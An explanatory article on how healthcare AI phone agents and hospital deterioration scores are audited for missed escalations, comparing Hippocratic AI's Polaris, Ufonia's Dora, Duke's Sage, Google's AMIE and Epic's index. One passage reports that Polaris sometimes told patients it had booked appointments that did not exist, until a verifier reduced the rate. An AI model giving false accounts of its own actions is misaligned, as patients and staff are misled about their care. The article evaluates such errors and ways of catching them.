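The comparison with human clinicians implies that they give wrong advice nearly one time in five. This is the most striking result in the table and the least well explained. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the human score as average performance on "equivalent tasks", and they add in a footnote that licensed physicians and nurses did the assessing. The table doesn't give the number of clinicians or calls behind the human score, so readers can't calculate its margin of error.

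The scoring could account for much of the gap. The agent's advice is marked as correct unless the test caller notices an error. If assessors instead graded the human clinicians against a checklist, a nurse who forgot to mention the normal range for a blood test would lose a mark that an agent might keep despite the same omission.

The 99.9% for Polaris 4 also depends on the mix of calls. According to the paper, it is a share of all connected calls, and many of those give little opportunity for a clinical error. If only one call in ten involved clinical advice, an agent that gave wrong advice in 1% of those calls would have an overall error rate of 0.1%. Human clinicians tested only on clinical questions would look worse even if they were just as accurate.

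According to the company's own figures, human clinicians made many more mistakes than Polaris 1.0 and 2.0, but none that risked severe harm or death, while both Polaris versions made some that did. The clinicians may have left things out more often than they said something dangerous, or the sample may have been too small to include a dangerous error. A fair test would give the clinicians and Polaris the same patients and records, and hide from the graders whether a person or a machine had answered.

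### From a logged failure to a changed model

Suppose a woman tells the agent, ten days after a hip replacement, that her calf is sore. The agent suggests gentle walking and moves on. Calf pain after this operation can be a sign of a blood clot, so a reviewer who reads the transcript marks the call as a missed escalation.

The company could change the escalation logic so that the agent always asks about swelling and breathlessness when a patient reports calf pain after joint surgery. It could also add a verifier, a separate model or rule that checks the agent's work, to look for the same pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues report that retrospective reviews lead to both kinds of change, and that clinicians' labels from test calls help train the verifiers.

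Hippocratic AI can also use the failure as training data. Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) describe how the company does this with simulated calls. The main model produces several possible replies at one point in a conversation, and nurses rank them, first by medical safety and accuracy, then by qualities such as empathy. If no reply is acceptable, the nurse writes a better one. The company then trains the model to prefer the nurse's reply to each of the rejected ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It leaves out pairs in which even the preferred reply was unacceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to favour unacceptable replies.

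The nurse's rewrite may be the wrong fix in the case of the woman with the sore calf. It has to follow any instructions the supervising models gave at that point in the call, because the company wants the main model to keep obeying them. If the escalation specialist failed to react to the calf pain, the company needs to fix the specialist. Training the main model to act without it would weaken the main model's obedience to the supervising models, which the whole system depends on.

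The most detailed published example of a repair concerns false booking confirmations. In 0.49% of cases across thousands of audited scheduling interactions, the agent told patients it had booked an appointment when no booking existed. The company added a verifier that checks the scheduling system during the call so the agent can correct itself, and the rate fell to 0.13%. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, another check after the call caught the remaining cases within minutes, which gave staff time to phone the patient back.

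Software can find this kind of booking error by itself because the correct details are in the scheduling system, but no database records whether a caller with a sore calf needed a nurse. Both kinds of error can occur in the same call, since patients mention symptoms in 2.74% of the company's scheduling calls.

Many of the improvements that Hippocratic AI credits to its first 1.85 million patient calls also concern errors that are easy to see. The company reports that between Polaris 2.0 and 3.0, the error rate for scheduling complex appointments fell from 8% to 0.5%, and accuracy in completing health risk forms rose from 90.5% to 98.5%. It also added models that recheck escalations after the main model has reasoned about them, but it doesn't report error rates from before and after that change.

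Polaris 4 may not have improved at clarifying unclear speech. The April 2026 paper gives it an error rate of 2.0% on this task, the same figure the company had already published for Polaris 3.0. The company may instead have reused the old result.

Reviewers also need to find out which part of the system failed before anyone retrains it. The audit of forms from live calls traced 60% of the calls with an error to speech recognition or the software that connects the parts, including cases where nobody had set up the form. The form model caused the other 40%. Retraining that model on every faulty form would teach it to compensate for errors from other parts of the system.

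### Calls that nobody labels

Reviewers who read only escalated calls can count false alarms but can't find missed escalations. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases get a label. For example, Hippocratic AI's website reports that more than 31,000 patients were "escalated appropriately to nursing care", but gives no count of patients who should have been escalated and weren't.

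Retraining on such labels makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent escalates 100 callers who complain of tiredness, and nurses decide that 90 of them didn't need help. A model retrained on those labels may stop escalating tired callers. If it does, the next batch of escalated calls will include none of them, and nobody will learn that 10 in every 100 still need a nurse. Retraining on escalated calls can therefore remove alerts, but those calls provide no evidence of which alerts are missing.

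A random audit of the calls that the agent did not escalate would supply that evidence. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* randomly chosen calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. An auditor who finds no misses in *n* calls can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*:

| Calls reviewed with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate |
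|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An audit of 300 calls that finds no misses cannot rule out a rate of 1,000 missed patients in every 100,000 calls. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only 80%, they need 37,500 calls to reach the same bound of 1 in 10,000. The audit applies only to the version that handled the calls, so reviewers need to start again after a major update.

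The same rule applies to the 0.00% figure for severe harm in the test calls. The confidence interval around the final version's 99.58% score (99.53% to 99.63%) implies roughly 64,000 test calls. Even if reviewers found no advice that risked severe harm in any of them, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 21,000 calls, or about 47 in a million. At the company's current scale, this risk is worth checking for in live calls.

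Hippocratic AI could feasibly audit 30,000 calls. At the 9.5-minute average it reported for Polaris 3.0, listening to them would take 4,750 hours, or about two and a half years of one nurse's working time. Reading transcripts would be faster. The company already rechecks forms in 2.5% of live calls. At that rate, it would recheck about 50,000 of WellSpan's nearly 2 million conversations. If nurses did this checking, they could also record whether each patient should have reached a human nurse.

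A reviewer can't see a symptom that the agent never asked about, so a hospital might randomly select 1% of the calls that the agent would not escalate and transfer them to a nurse while the patient is still on the line. The nurse could ask further questions and help at once if something was wrong. At the August 2025 escalation rate, this would add about 990 calls to the 770 already escalated in every 100,000. That would more than double the nurses' work, so it makes more sense as an occasional check than as a permanent one.

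### Automated raters

An automated rater can score every call, which no team of nurses could do. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the company's raters assess tone, empathy and adherence to policy, among other things. They do not list missed escalations, although a check on adherence to policy might catch some.

Hippocratic AI uses people to judge safety in its benchmarks. *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* explains that three registered nurses label each of 3,400 call transcripts for escalation, and a senior clinician decides the cases on which they don't agree well enough. A general-purpose model, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges open-ended tasks that don't involve safety. The company calibrates this model to correlate highly with human raters but doesn't give the correlation. Using nurses instead of a general-purpose model to label escalations is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't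 show how well the company's own raters would do on live calls.

The company reports correct escalation decisions in 99.75% of the 3,400 transcripts, so about 8 were wrong. Like the 0.07% error rate for live calls, this score combines missed escalations with false alarms, so the share of needed escalations that were missed could be well above 0.25%.

Agreement with clinicians is also a misleading way to judge an automated rater when misses are rare. Suppose 70 of 100,000 unescalated calls should have gone to a nurse. A rater that never flags anything agrees with clinicians on 99.93% of the calls. A rater that catches 80% of the misses and wrongly flags 1% of the other calls agrees on only 98.99%, but it is far more useful because nurses who read the roughly 1,055 calls it flags will find 56 of the 70 misses. In a random sample of the same size, they would find fewer than one on average.

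Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is only slightly better. The rater that flags nothing scores 0 and the useful one scores about 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital would learn more from a rater's sensitivity and specificity.

Measuring sensitivity requires many known misses. At 70 per 100,000, a company would have to review about 143,000 random calls to find 100 of them. Test calls can supply misses with less reviewing, because a clinician can play a patient who needs a nurse. But a rater that does well with clinicians who describe their symptoms clearly may do worse with patients who mumble or change the subject. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so the company needs their agreement rate for comparison.

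A rater can't replace the random audit either. In the example, 14 misses remain among the nearly 99,000 calls the rater did not flag, and reviewers would have to read about 21,000 of those calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rater was trained on the same clinicians' labels as the agent's supervising models, it may miss the same symptoms they do, and the 14 remaining patients may all have the same problem.

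### When a useful alert looks like a false alarm

Complete labels can still mislead if they record only what happened to the patient. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff respond to the alerts, and treatment prevents 15 of those 40 from deteriorating. The log then shows 25 deteriorations, and the alerts for the 15 patients who were helped look like false alarms.

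If a developer retrains the model on this log without allowing for treatment, it will estimate the risk for such patients at 25%, when their risk without help is 40%. If the hospital's threshold is 30%, the new version sends no alerts for them. Of the next 100 such patients, 40 deteriorate, including 15 whom an alert would have saved. Retraining on those outcomes may bring the alerts back, and the cycle can then repeat. The underestimate grows as treatment becomes more effective. If staff had saved all 40 patients, the log would show no deterioration, and the patients would appear to have been at no risk.

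When an alert prevents a readmission, the outcome can make the alert look unnecessary. Hippocratic AI avoids much of this problem because its reviewers mostly judge whether the agent handled the conversation correctly. If the agent transfers a man with heart failure whose weight is rising, and a nurse adjusts his tablets, a reviewer can mark the transfer as correct even though he never returns to hospital. The risk is greater for the company's orchestrators, which decide whom to phone to meet goals such as fewer readmissions. An orchestrator that learned from readmission records alone couldn't distinguish patients whom earlier calls had kept out of hospital from patients who didn't need a call.

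One remedy is to label treated patients separately. Clinicians can review each case and judge whether the patient needed the treatment, or developers can include treatment in the model and estimate the risk without it. The second method requires data on similar patients who were not treated, which a hospital that responds to every alert will not have. Counting every treated patient as a true emergency would overstate the risk. If staff treated 60 of the 100 flagged patients as a precaution, the model would learn a risk of at least 60%.

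A holdout set provides those patients. The software scores a small, randomly chosen group but sends no alerts, and staff care for them as they would without it. With 100 flagged patients in the group, the hospital would expect 40 to deteriorate, and its estimate of the risk would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to show that 25% is too low. But about 15 of those 40 would not have deteriorated with an alert. A hospital could defend this while it doesn't know whether the alerts help, but could hardly do so once it has good evidence that they do. Limiting the holdout to patients just above the threshold would reduce the harm but reveal little about those at highest risk.

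Developers can also run a new version silently, so that it processes live cases alongside the old one without acting on them. This identifies the patients who would lose an alert before they lose it, but it does not correct the labels, because staff are still responding to the old version's alerts. If Hippocratic AI had run Polaris 4 silently on the calls of June 2025, and Polaris 4 had escalated at its August rate, it would have declined at least 2,630 of the 3,400 escalations in every 100,000 calls. Nurses could have read a sample of those to find out how many were false alarms.

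Silent running works less well for an agent that talks than for a score calculated from blood tests. A new version might have asked the woman with the sore calf whether her leg was swollen, but the recording contains only her answers to the old version's questions. The company therefore has to test the new version in live conversations, first with clinicians playing patients and then with a small number of real patients, while a nurse listens and can take over.

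## Tests that compare an AI agent's decisions with clinicians'

A hospital can measure missed escalations directly if a clinician listens to every call and decides, without knowing what the software decided, whether the patient needs further care. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) tested Dora this way in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*. Dora, made by the Oxford company Ufonia, is a telephone agent that calls NHS patients a few weeks after cataract surgery. The researchers recruited 225 patients at hospitals in London and Oxford between September 2021 and January 2022, and included 202 in the analysis.

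Dora asks about redness, pain, problems with vision, new floaters and flashing lights. It then recommends either discharge from hospital eye care or a further review. One of two ophthalmologists supervised each call live and could take over. They recorded their own decision about each symptom and about the patient, and they couldn't see Dora's. The ophthalmologist's decision determined the patient's care, so a mistake by Dora did not cost anyone a review. Dora completed 195 calls without help:

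| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 | 117 |
| Total | 64 | 131 | 195 |

Dora's sensitivity was 94% (60 of 64) and its specificity 86% (113 of 131). Kappa was 0.76 for the overall decision and between 0.79 and 0.97 for the five symptoms.

Dora escalated 78 of 195 calls, or 40%, but that rate alone doesn't show whether it escalated the right ones. Software that picked 78 patients at random would have the same rate and would miss about 38 of the 64 who needed a review. If the ophthalmologists had judged only the calls that Dora escalated, they would have found its 18 false alarms but none of its 4 misses.

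Having clinicians judge every call is practical when many patients need help. Dora's calls averaged about seven and a half minutes, so the ophthalmologists found the 64 patients who needed help in roughly 24 hours of listening. At most about 840 in every 100,000 of Hippocratic AI's callers needed a human, if the company's error rate is a share of all calls. Clinicians would have to judge about 7,600 of those calls to find 64 such patients, which would take 1,200 hours at 9.5 minutes a call.

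Dora's symptom results also show why an error rate across all calls can mislead. Dora missed a symptom in 7 of 948 symptom assessments, or 0.7%, but most patients had no symptoms. The confidence intervals that Meinert and colleagues give imply that the ophthalmologists identified only 62 symptoms, so Dora missed 11% of them. It did worst on vision, missing 4 of 12 problems, perhaps because patients struggled to describe a subtle change in their sight with a yes or no. Ufonia kept the software unchanged during the study and has since revised the vision question.

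### Problems that a phone call can't detect

When a clinician called back the four patients whom only Dora would have discharged, none needed further review. The ophthalmologists were also cautious, as only 23 of the 64 patients they wanted reviewed needed a face-to-face appointment after the callback. Dora had escalated all 23, but with so few patients, its true miss rate for such cases could be as high as 12%.

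The researchers then checked hospital records for three months after surgery. Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, 11 had an unexpected change in their treatment or follow-up. The ophthalmologist had agreed to discharge all 11. Most of these changes came after planned examinations found a few inflammatory cells in the eyes of patients without symptoms, a finding that doctors often leave untreated. Planned visits led to changes for 7 of the 37 patients at the London hospital, which examined all of them, and for 3 of the 80 in Oxford, which examined about half. Some of that gap is probably because London examined a larger share of its patients.

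A later Dutch trial, which compared Dora's calls with ordinary clinical follow-up, had the same difficulty. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports 100% sensitivity against a clinician's telephone consultation one week after surgery. At four weeks, face-to-face examinations found problems in four patients without symptoms. Both Dora and the clinician who reviewed its calls had missed all four. Comparing Dora with a clinician who has only the same conversation to go on can't reveal misses of this kind.

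The Dutch version treats incomplete information as a possible concern, which produces more false alarms but protects patients whose answers the software didn't understand. In the British study, 7 of the 202 calls ended early, and in routine use a clinician would call those patients back. Handling incomplete calls this way matters more for an agent like Hippocratic AI's, because nearly half of its connected mammogram calls at WellSpan ended early.

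None of the patients in Meinert and colleagues' study had endophthalmitis, a serious infection inside the eye, or retinal detachment, so the researchers couldn't test whether Dora catches the complications that most need a fast response. Only 225 of the 767 eligible patients took part, and the study excluded people who had hearing or cognitive difficulties or didn't speak fluent English. The study compared Dora's decisions on each call with those of only one ophthalmologist. Two of the study's other authors worked for Ufonia at the time, and both ophthalmologists joined the company afterwards, though they had made their decisions without seeing Dora's.

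After the study came out, Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians' time* reported, citing the BBC, that nine NHS trusts were using Dora, which had made more than 12,000 follow-up calls in a year. In routine use, nobody listens to the calls, and patients whom Dora discharges get no further assessment from a hospital clinician. If 12% of those 12,000 patients needed a face-to-face appointment, as in the study, the results are consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 170 missed patients a year. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, concludes that Dora's results are good enough to support further clinical trials but not to justify replacing ordinary visits everywhere.

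### Duke's cancer triage line

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina uses a voice agent to answer incoming calls, so the patient has already decided to seek help. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending the agent to all eight of its sites. During a pilot, the proportion of calls sent directly to triage nurses fell by almost two-thirds. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* that it fell from 75% to 26%, and identifies the agent as Sage, from the company Ellipsis Health. Sage is expected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time posts.

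Of every 1,000 calls, 490 that would once have gone directly to a nurse no longer do. Yesil writes that Sage collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical, such as scheduling. He doesn't say where those 490 calls went or how many of the callers reached a nurse later. Because the figure covers only calls that went "directly" to a nurse, the 490 could include callers who spoke to Sage first and a nurse an hour later.

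The rule for bringing in a nurse is also unclear. If Sage sorts calls by what the patient asks for, a chemotherapy patient who asks to move an appointment because she feels shivery might be sent to a scheduler. Yesil warns that even a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in such patients. Ellipsis Health has announced it is adding clinical triage protocols from another company, Clearstep, to Sage. These could provide a stricter rule, but it isn't clear whether Duke's line uses them.

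Yesil doesn't report how many urgent calls Sage failed to send to a nurse, and cautions that a fall in calls is not evidence of safer decisions. If 1% of the 490 callers diverted in every 1,000 calls needed urgent care, about 5 patients would be at risk. The pilot's headline figure would be the same if none of them did, and Duke's nurses would simply have more time for the patients who need them. Duke could find out by asking nurses to judge the urgency of a random sample of diverted calls without seeing where Sage had sent them.

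Infinitus (2026), another vendor, reports a "0% under-triage rate" in real-world use for a system that scores the clinical risk of every exchange in a call, whatever the patient's reason for calling. That figure means little without the number of emergencies it is based on. A system that caught 30 out of 30 emergencies could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

### A physician who approves every case

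Clinicians do not assess every patient that Dora and Sage handle. Google tested an arrangement in which a physician approves every case before the patient receives any diagnosis or treatment plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers adapted AMIE, a research system that interviews patients by text, to take a medical history without giving individual advice.

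One model interviews the patient. A second checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation meant for that patient. After the interview, a third model writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits the note or the message, and then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this at any time after the interview, so nobody has to supervise the interview live.

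One comparison group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Both worked under the same ban on advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, once with each group and once with AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians then judged the results.

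| Share of the 60 scenarios | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Independent physicians rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

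AMIE also covered 64% of the warning signs that an interviewer should ask about, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. It still left out more than a third, so a physician who reads the transcript later won't find that information there, although the gap might prompt a follow-up.

The first row also shows that AMIE gave individual advice in 6 of the 60 interviews despite the second model's checks, so some patients would have received advice that no physician had approved.

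The physicians' approvals were not reliable enough for this arrangement. The reviewing physicians sent AMIE's message in 56 of 60 cases, but the independent physicians considered the decision appropriate in only 30. They therefore judged at least 26 of the approvals inappropriate, most often because the reviewer hadn't edited the note properly. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. The reviewers did often add escalations that the draft lacked, which a hospital would want from this step. Even so, a hospital that recorded every case as "physician-approved" would learn little about how many mistakes its physicians were catching.

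Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A physician with time for 30 consultations could therefore approve about 50 cases. Dora would save more time, since a clinician would need to call back only about 40% of its patients. Having a physician approve every case makes sense where a wrong decision is dangerous and cases are few, but it would take a lot of physicians' time for millions of routine calls.

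Waiting for approval can also be dangerous for a patient having a heart attack. In a commercial service from TriageLogic (2026), urgent concerns go to a nurse immediately, and a nurse reviews and finalises every case. The software can still fail to recognise an emergency and escalate it, though the nurse who reviews the case later may catch the mistake.

### What actors leave out

Using actors means that researchers know the right diagnosis in advance, can give three groups the same case, and harm nobody if an interviewer misses something. But Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates the clinicians. Physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong, and the early-career group had trouble not doing so. The reviewing physicians were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, but a reviewer with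 a real patient and a long queue might be more careful or more hurried.

Real patients also sometimes end a conversation before the agent has finished. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied another Google agent, which helps people prepare for a medical appointment, with 802 adults who had said they wanted to prepare for one. They completed the process in only 58% of 866 conversations. Clinicians rated a sample of the completed conversations, so the high safety ratings don't cover the people who stopped early. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, which is a reason not to treat patient satisfaction as evidence of sound clinical decisions. The study did not test escalation, but an agent that escalates only at the end of its questions would miss anyone who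 stopped before then.

### PatientAgentBench

Some tests also replace the actors with software. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, tested ten language models in the same 1,200 conversations with a simulated patient. Each model could consult a health record and use 15 tools to book appointments, manage prescriptions or start a telehealth visit. A panel of language models then scored the conversations against 102 criteria in six areas, including triage.

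In a hypothetical example of how the scoring treats escalation, two agents receive the same request and use the booking tool correctly, so they get the same workflow score. The first books an appointment without asking how bad the symptoms are and scores poorly on safety and triage. The second asks, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and escalates to an urgent telehealth visit.

Triage separated the models more than any other area. The weakest model passed in 32% of conversations and the strongest in 88%, which leaves 144 failures in 1,200 conversations. Agents often carried out an administrative request without checking whether the patient was ill. The same mistake would endanger the shivery caller in the Duke example. The most capable models failed on safety and workflow in only 1–3% of cases, but in some of those cases they left out crisis resources in an emergency. Since stronger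 models did better, later ones may well improve further. A finished product may also do better than these results suggest, because Vatanparvar and colleagues gave every model the same basic setup, without extra supervising models like those in Polaris.

An agent can fail on triage by booking an appointment without asking about symptoms, even if the patient turns out to be fine, so the 12% failure rate is not a rate of missed escalations.

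Licensed clinicians checked the panel's scoring, and their scores were within one point of the panel's 79–93% of the time, about as often as clinicians agreed this closely with each other. Two raters scoring at random on a five-point scale would agree this closely 52% of the time, and raters who mostly gave fours and fives would almost always do so. The agreement supports the average score but is weaker evidence that the panel notices a rare, dangerous omission.

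Researchers could get a more useful figure from the benchmark's existing conversations. Each scenario specifies a condition and severity, so clinicians could mark in advance which patients need a human at once. Researchers could then count how many of those patients each model escalated, and how many of the others it escalated needlessly.

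## Hospital deterioration scores and where their alerts go

Unlike a company that phones patients at home, a hospital that calculates deterioration scores eventually learns which patients collapsed. But it still has to get each alert to someone who will go to the bedside. Some hospitals send alerts straight to the rapid response team. Others send them to a remote nurse who checks the chart first, or to the patient's own nurse. One system sends no alert and only displays its score in the record. Studies of all four arrangements report fewer deaths, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show which arrangement works best.

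### The Epic Deterioration Index

Many American hospitals already have a deterioration score, the Epic Deterioration Index, because the software company Epic supplies it with its electronic health record. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study at Stanford Hospital, describes it as a regression model that turns 31 measurements from the record into a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a comparison with a rival score, noted that Epic had not published details of the model's structure or training, so hospitals have to judge it by testing it on their own patients.

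The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, but if nurses on a ward take vital signs every four hours, 16 calculations in a row may use the same blood pressure. A patient who gets worse just after a check may keep the same score until somebody enters a new measurement.

Edelson (2024) compared Epic's index with five other scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died within 24 hours of an observation. Yale New Haven Health reports that, at comparable thresholds, eCART, one of the other scores, would have identified over 300 more deteriorating patients than Epic's index while triggering alerts for nearly 48,000 fewer patients. Edelson helped develop eCART, so an independent replication would be useful.

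### Straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, spent about a year working out how to use the index before introducing it everywhere in March 2024. According to Becker's, in *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients. After correcting for oversensitivity, the committee set the threshold for a "red" alert at 60. It sent these alerts to the rapid response team instead of the attending physician or the bedside nurse, to reduce administrative work and avoid delays. Team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

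The team consists of a nurse and either a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*. No published account of the programme gives a deadline for reaching the bedside.

Other hospitals had already tried the same route with simpler scores. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital where ward nurses had recorded vital signs by hand, calculated a warning score and called the team. After a wireless network began sending the scores to the team automatically, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports that deaths in a British hospital fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

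The RWJBarnabas evaluation, which Thomas Nahass and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026, is much larger, covering 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The raw death rates imply a 24% reduction in the odds, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement.

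A before-and-after study cannot separate a programme's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, unless the researchers can measure those changes and adjust for them. At RWJBarnabas, other changes included a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths, according to AONL, and Becker's reports that the system was still installing Epic's record software in 2024. The researchers attribute the results to a combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the team.

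The definition of a high-risk patient is another problem. If nurses trained on the index check patients more often, they will record more abnormal values, and more patients with brief or mild problems will reach 60. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall even if no lives were saved. Risk adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that the recorded data reflect how ill the patients were.

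The comparison group, patients who scored 55 to 59, helps to separate these explanations. These patients were nearly as ill as those who triggered an alert, and they were in the same hospitals at the same time, with the same new record system, but the software sent no red alert about them. If deaths fell as much in this group as among patients who reached 60, something other than the alerts probably caused the improvement. The alerts are a much more likely cause if deaths fell only among patients who reached the threshold.

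The comparison is imperfect because staff education could make nurses more attentive to a patient scoring 57, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. A team busy with red alerts could also have less time for that patient, which would exaggerate the benefit. Patients whose scores rise from 57 to 61 leave the comparison group, so it keeps only those who did not get much worse. That happens in both periods, so the change over time is more informative than the death rate itself. Rutgers Health gives results only for the high-risk patients.

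The share of high-risk stays in which staff activated the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Of the results, this is the one most plausibly explained by where the alerts went, because the messages went to the team that had to act. The extra activations probably can't explain the whole drop in deaths, because more than one in four of them would have had to save a life. Applied to the earlier death rate, the adjusted odds ratio means about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, while the number of stays with an activation rose by 122 per 1,000. Some of the benefit probably came from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, or from changes unrelated to the messages.

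Even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no activation. Suppressed alerts may account for some of them, and in others the team may have read the message and decided not to visit. A hospital would need its event log to tell these cases apart from unanswered alerts.

Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, argues that the programme prevented unnecessary intensive care, because the extra visits did not lead to a surge in transfers. The transfer rate would also have stayed flat if many of the extra visits had changed nothing, though the fall in deaths makes this less likely.

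RWJBarnabas can use its new process for reviewing deaths to find missed escalations, provided that the reviewers include patients who died without ever scoring 60. The process won't find patients who survived a late rescue. Rutgers Health also mentions continuous monitoring of the tool's performance but doesn't explain who checks individual alerts. The researchers are now studying patients whose scores rise quickly. This could help a patient whose score rises from 20 to 55 in an hour, which currently triggers no red alert.

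### When the software holds an alert back

A patient whose score stays above 60 for six hours could trigger 24 alerts, one for each recalculation. Hospitals prevent this with suppression rules, which set when the software should not send an alert. At RWJBarnabas, according to Pennic, the software sends no red alert about patients who are receiving intensive care or comfort care (treatment to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life), or who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

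Suppressing alerts during intensive care makes sense because critical-care staff are already there. Suppressing them during comfort care spares a dying patient an unwanted emergency visit, but it depends on an up-to-date record. If a patient changes his mind about treatment and nobody updates the order, the software will keep suppressing his alerts.

The six-hour rule is riskier because it is safe only if somebody dealt with the earlier alert. At Duke University's hospitals, software described by DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, checks patients every 20 minutes and sends a page when a patient's risk passes a threshold. It then sends no more notifications about that patient for six hours, to reduce alert fatigue and allow time for new data. As DIHI describes the rule, the six hours start when the page is sent, whether or not anyone responds. If the pager's battery is flat, staff miss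 the first alert and any others that would have followed in those six hours.

A safer rule would start the six hours only when someone records a visit. The software could also send a new alert if the score rises well above its earlier level, such as from 62 at midnight to 85 at two in the morning. Both changes would bring back some of the repeated alerts that the rule is meant to prevent.

The opposite approach is to repeat an alert until someone answers it, which protects against a missed message. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes surgical wards where a nurse got a reminder if she had not acknowledged an alert within 15 minutes. An alert still unacknowledged after 30 minutes went to the senior nurse in charge.

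### A remote nurse who checks first

St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, uses the same index with a similar threshold but sends alerts to a virtual response centre instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports that a score above 60 triggers an alert to the centre, where a nurse monitors three screens showing the status of all patients. When a patient is deteriorating quickly, the software may also alert the care team or the rapid response unit directly. In one case, Anna Stone, a St. Luke's nurse, had just noticed a patient's fast heart rate when a critical-care doctor arrived. An automatic alert about falling oxygen levels had already reached the critical-care team.

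The St. Luke's hospital network reports that cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024, and that survival after an arrest rose from 24% to 36%. These are its own figures, with no comparison group. An increase in "do not attempt resuscitation" orders could also produce both changes. When critical-care staff see more patients early, they have more conversations about whether a patient wants resuscitation. Subbe and colleagues counted 99 of these orders before their automatic alerts and 135 afterwards. Staff don't attempt resuscitation on a patient with such an order, so that death may not count as a cardiac arrest. Since these patients tend to be the sickest, survival among the remaining arrests would rise as well. The newspaper's report doesn't include total deaths, which would show whether the alerts saved lives.

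Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 21 hospitals in Northern California, had used remote nurses on a larger scale years earlier. Its Advance Alert Monitor began as a two-hospital pilot, described in *Piloting electronic medical record-based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (2016). When the software flags a patient, remote nurses review the patient's records and pass their findings to the rapid response team at the patient's hospital.

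Kaiser chose its threshold based on the workload it would create, which was about one new alert a day for every 35 ward patients. At that rate, 3,500 patients produce 100 alerts a day. If each review takes 15 minutes, that is 25 hours of work a day, or slightly more than one nurse on duty around the clock. A network of hospitals can therefore justify employing staff to review alerts, even though a single ward with one alert a day could not.

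A remote nurse can also make a lower threshold practical. In the earlier example, the lower threshold produced 114 alerts, of which 16 were warranted, for a ward that could answer only 48. Suppose a remote nurse dismisses 80% of the false alarms and one warranted alert. The ward then receives about 35 alerts and can answer all of them, reaching 15 of the patients who need help, compared with 12 under the higher threshold without a remote nurse.

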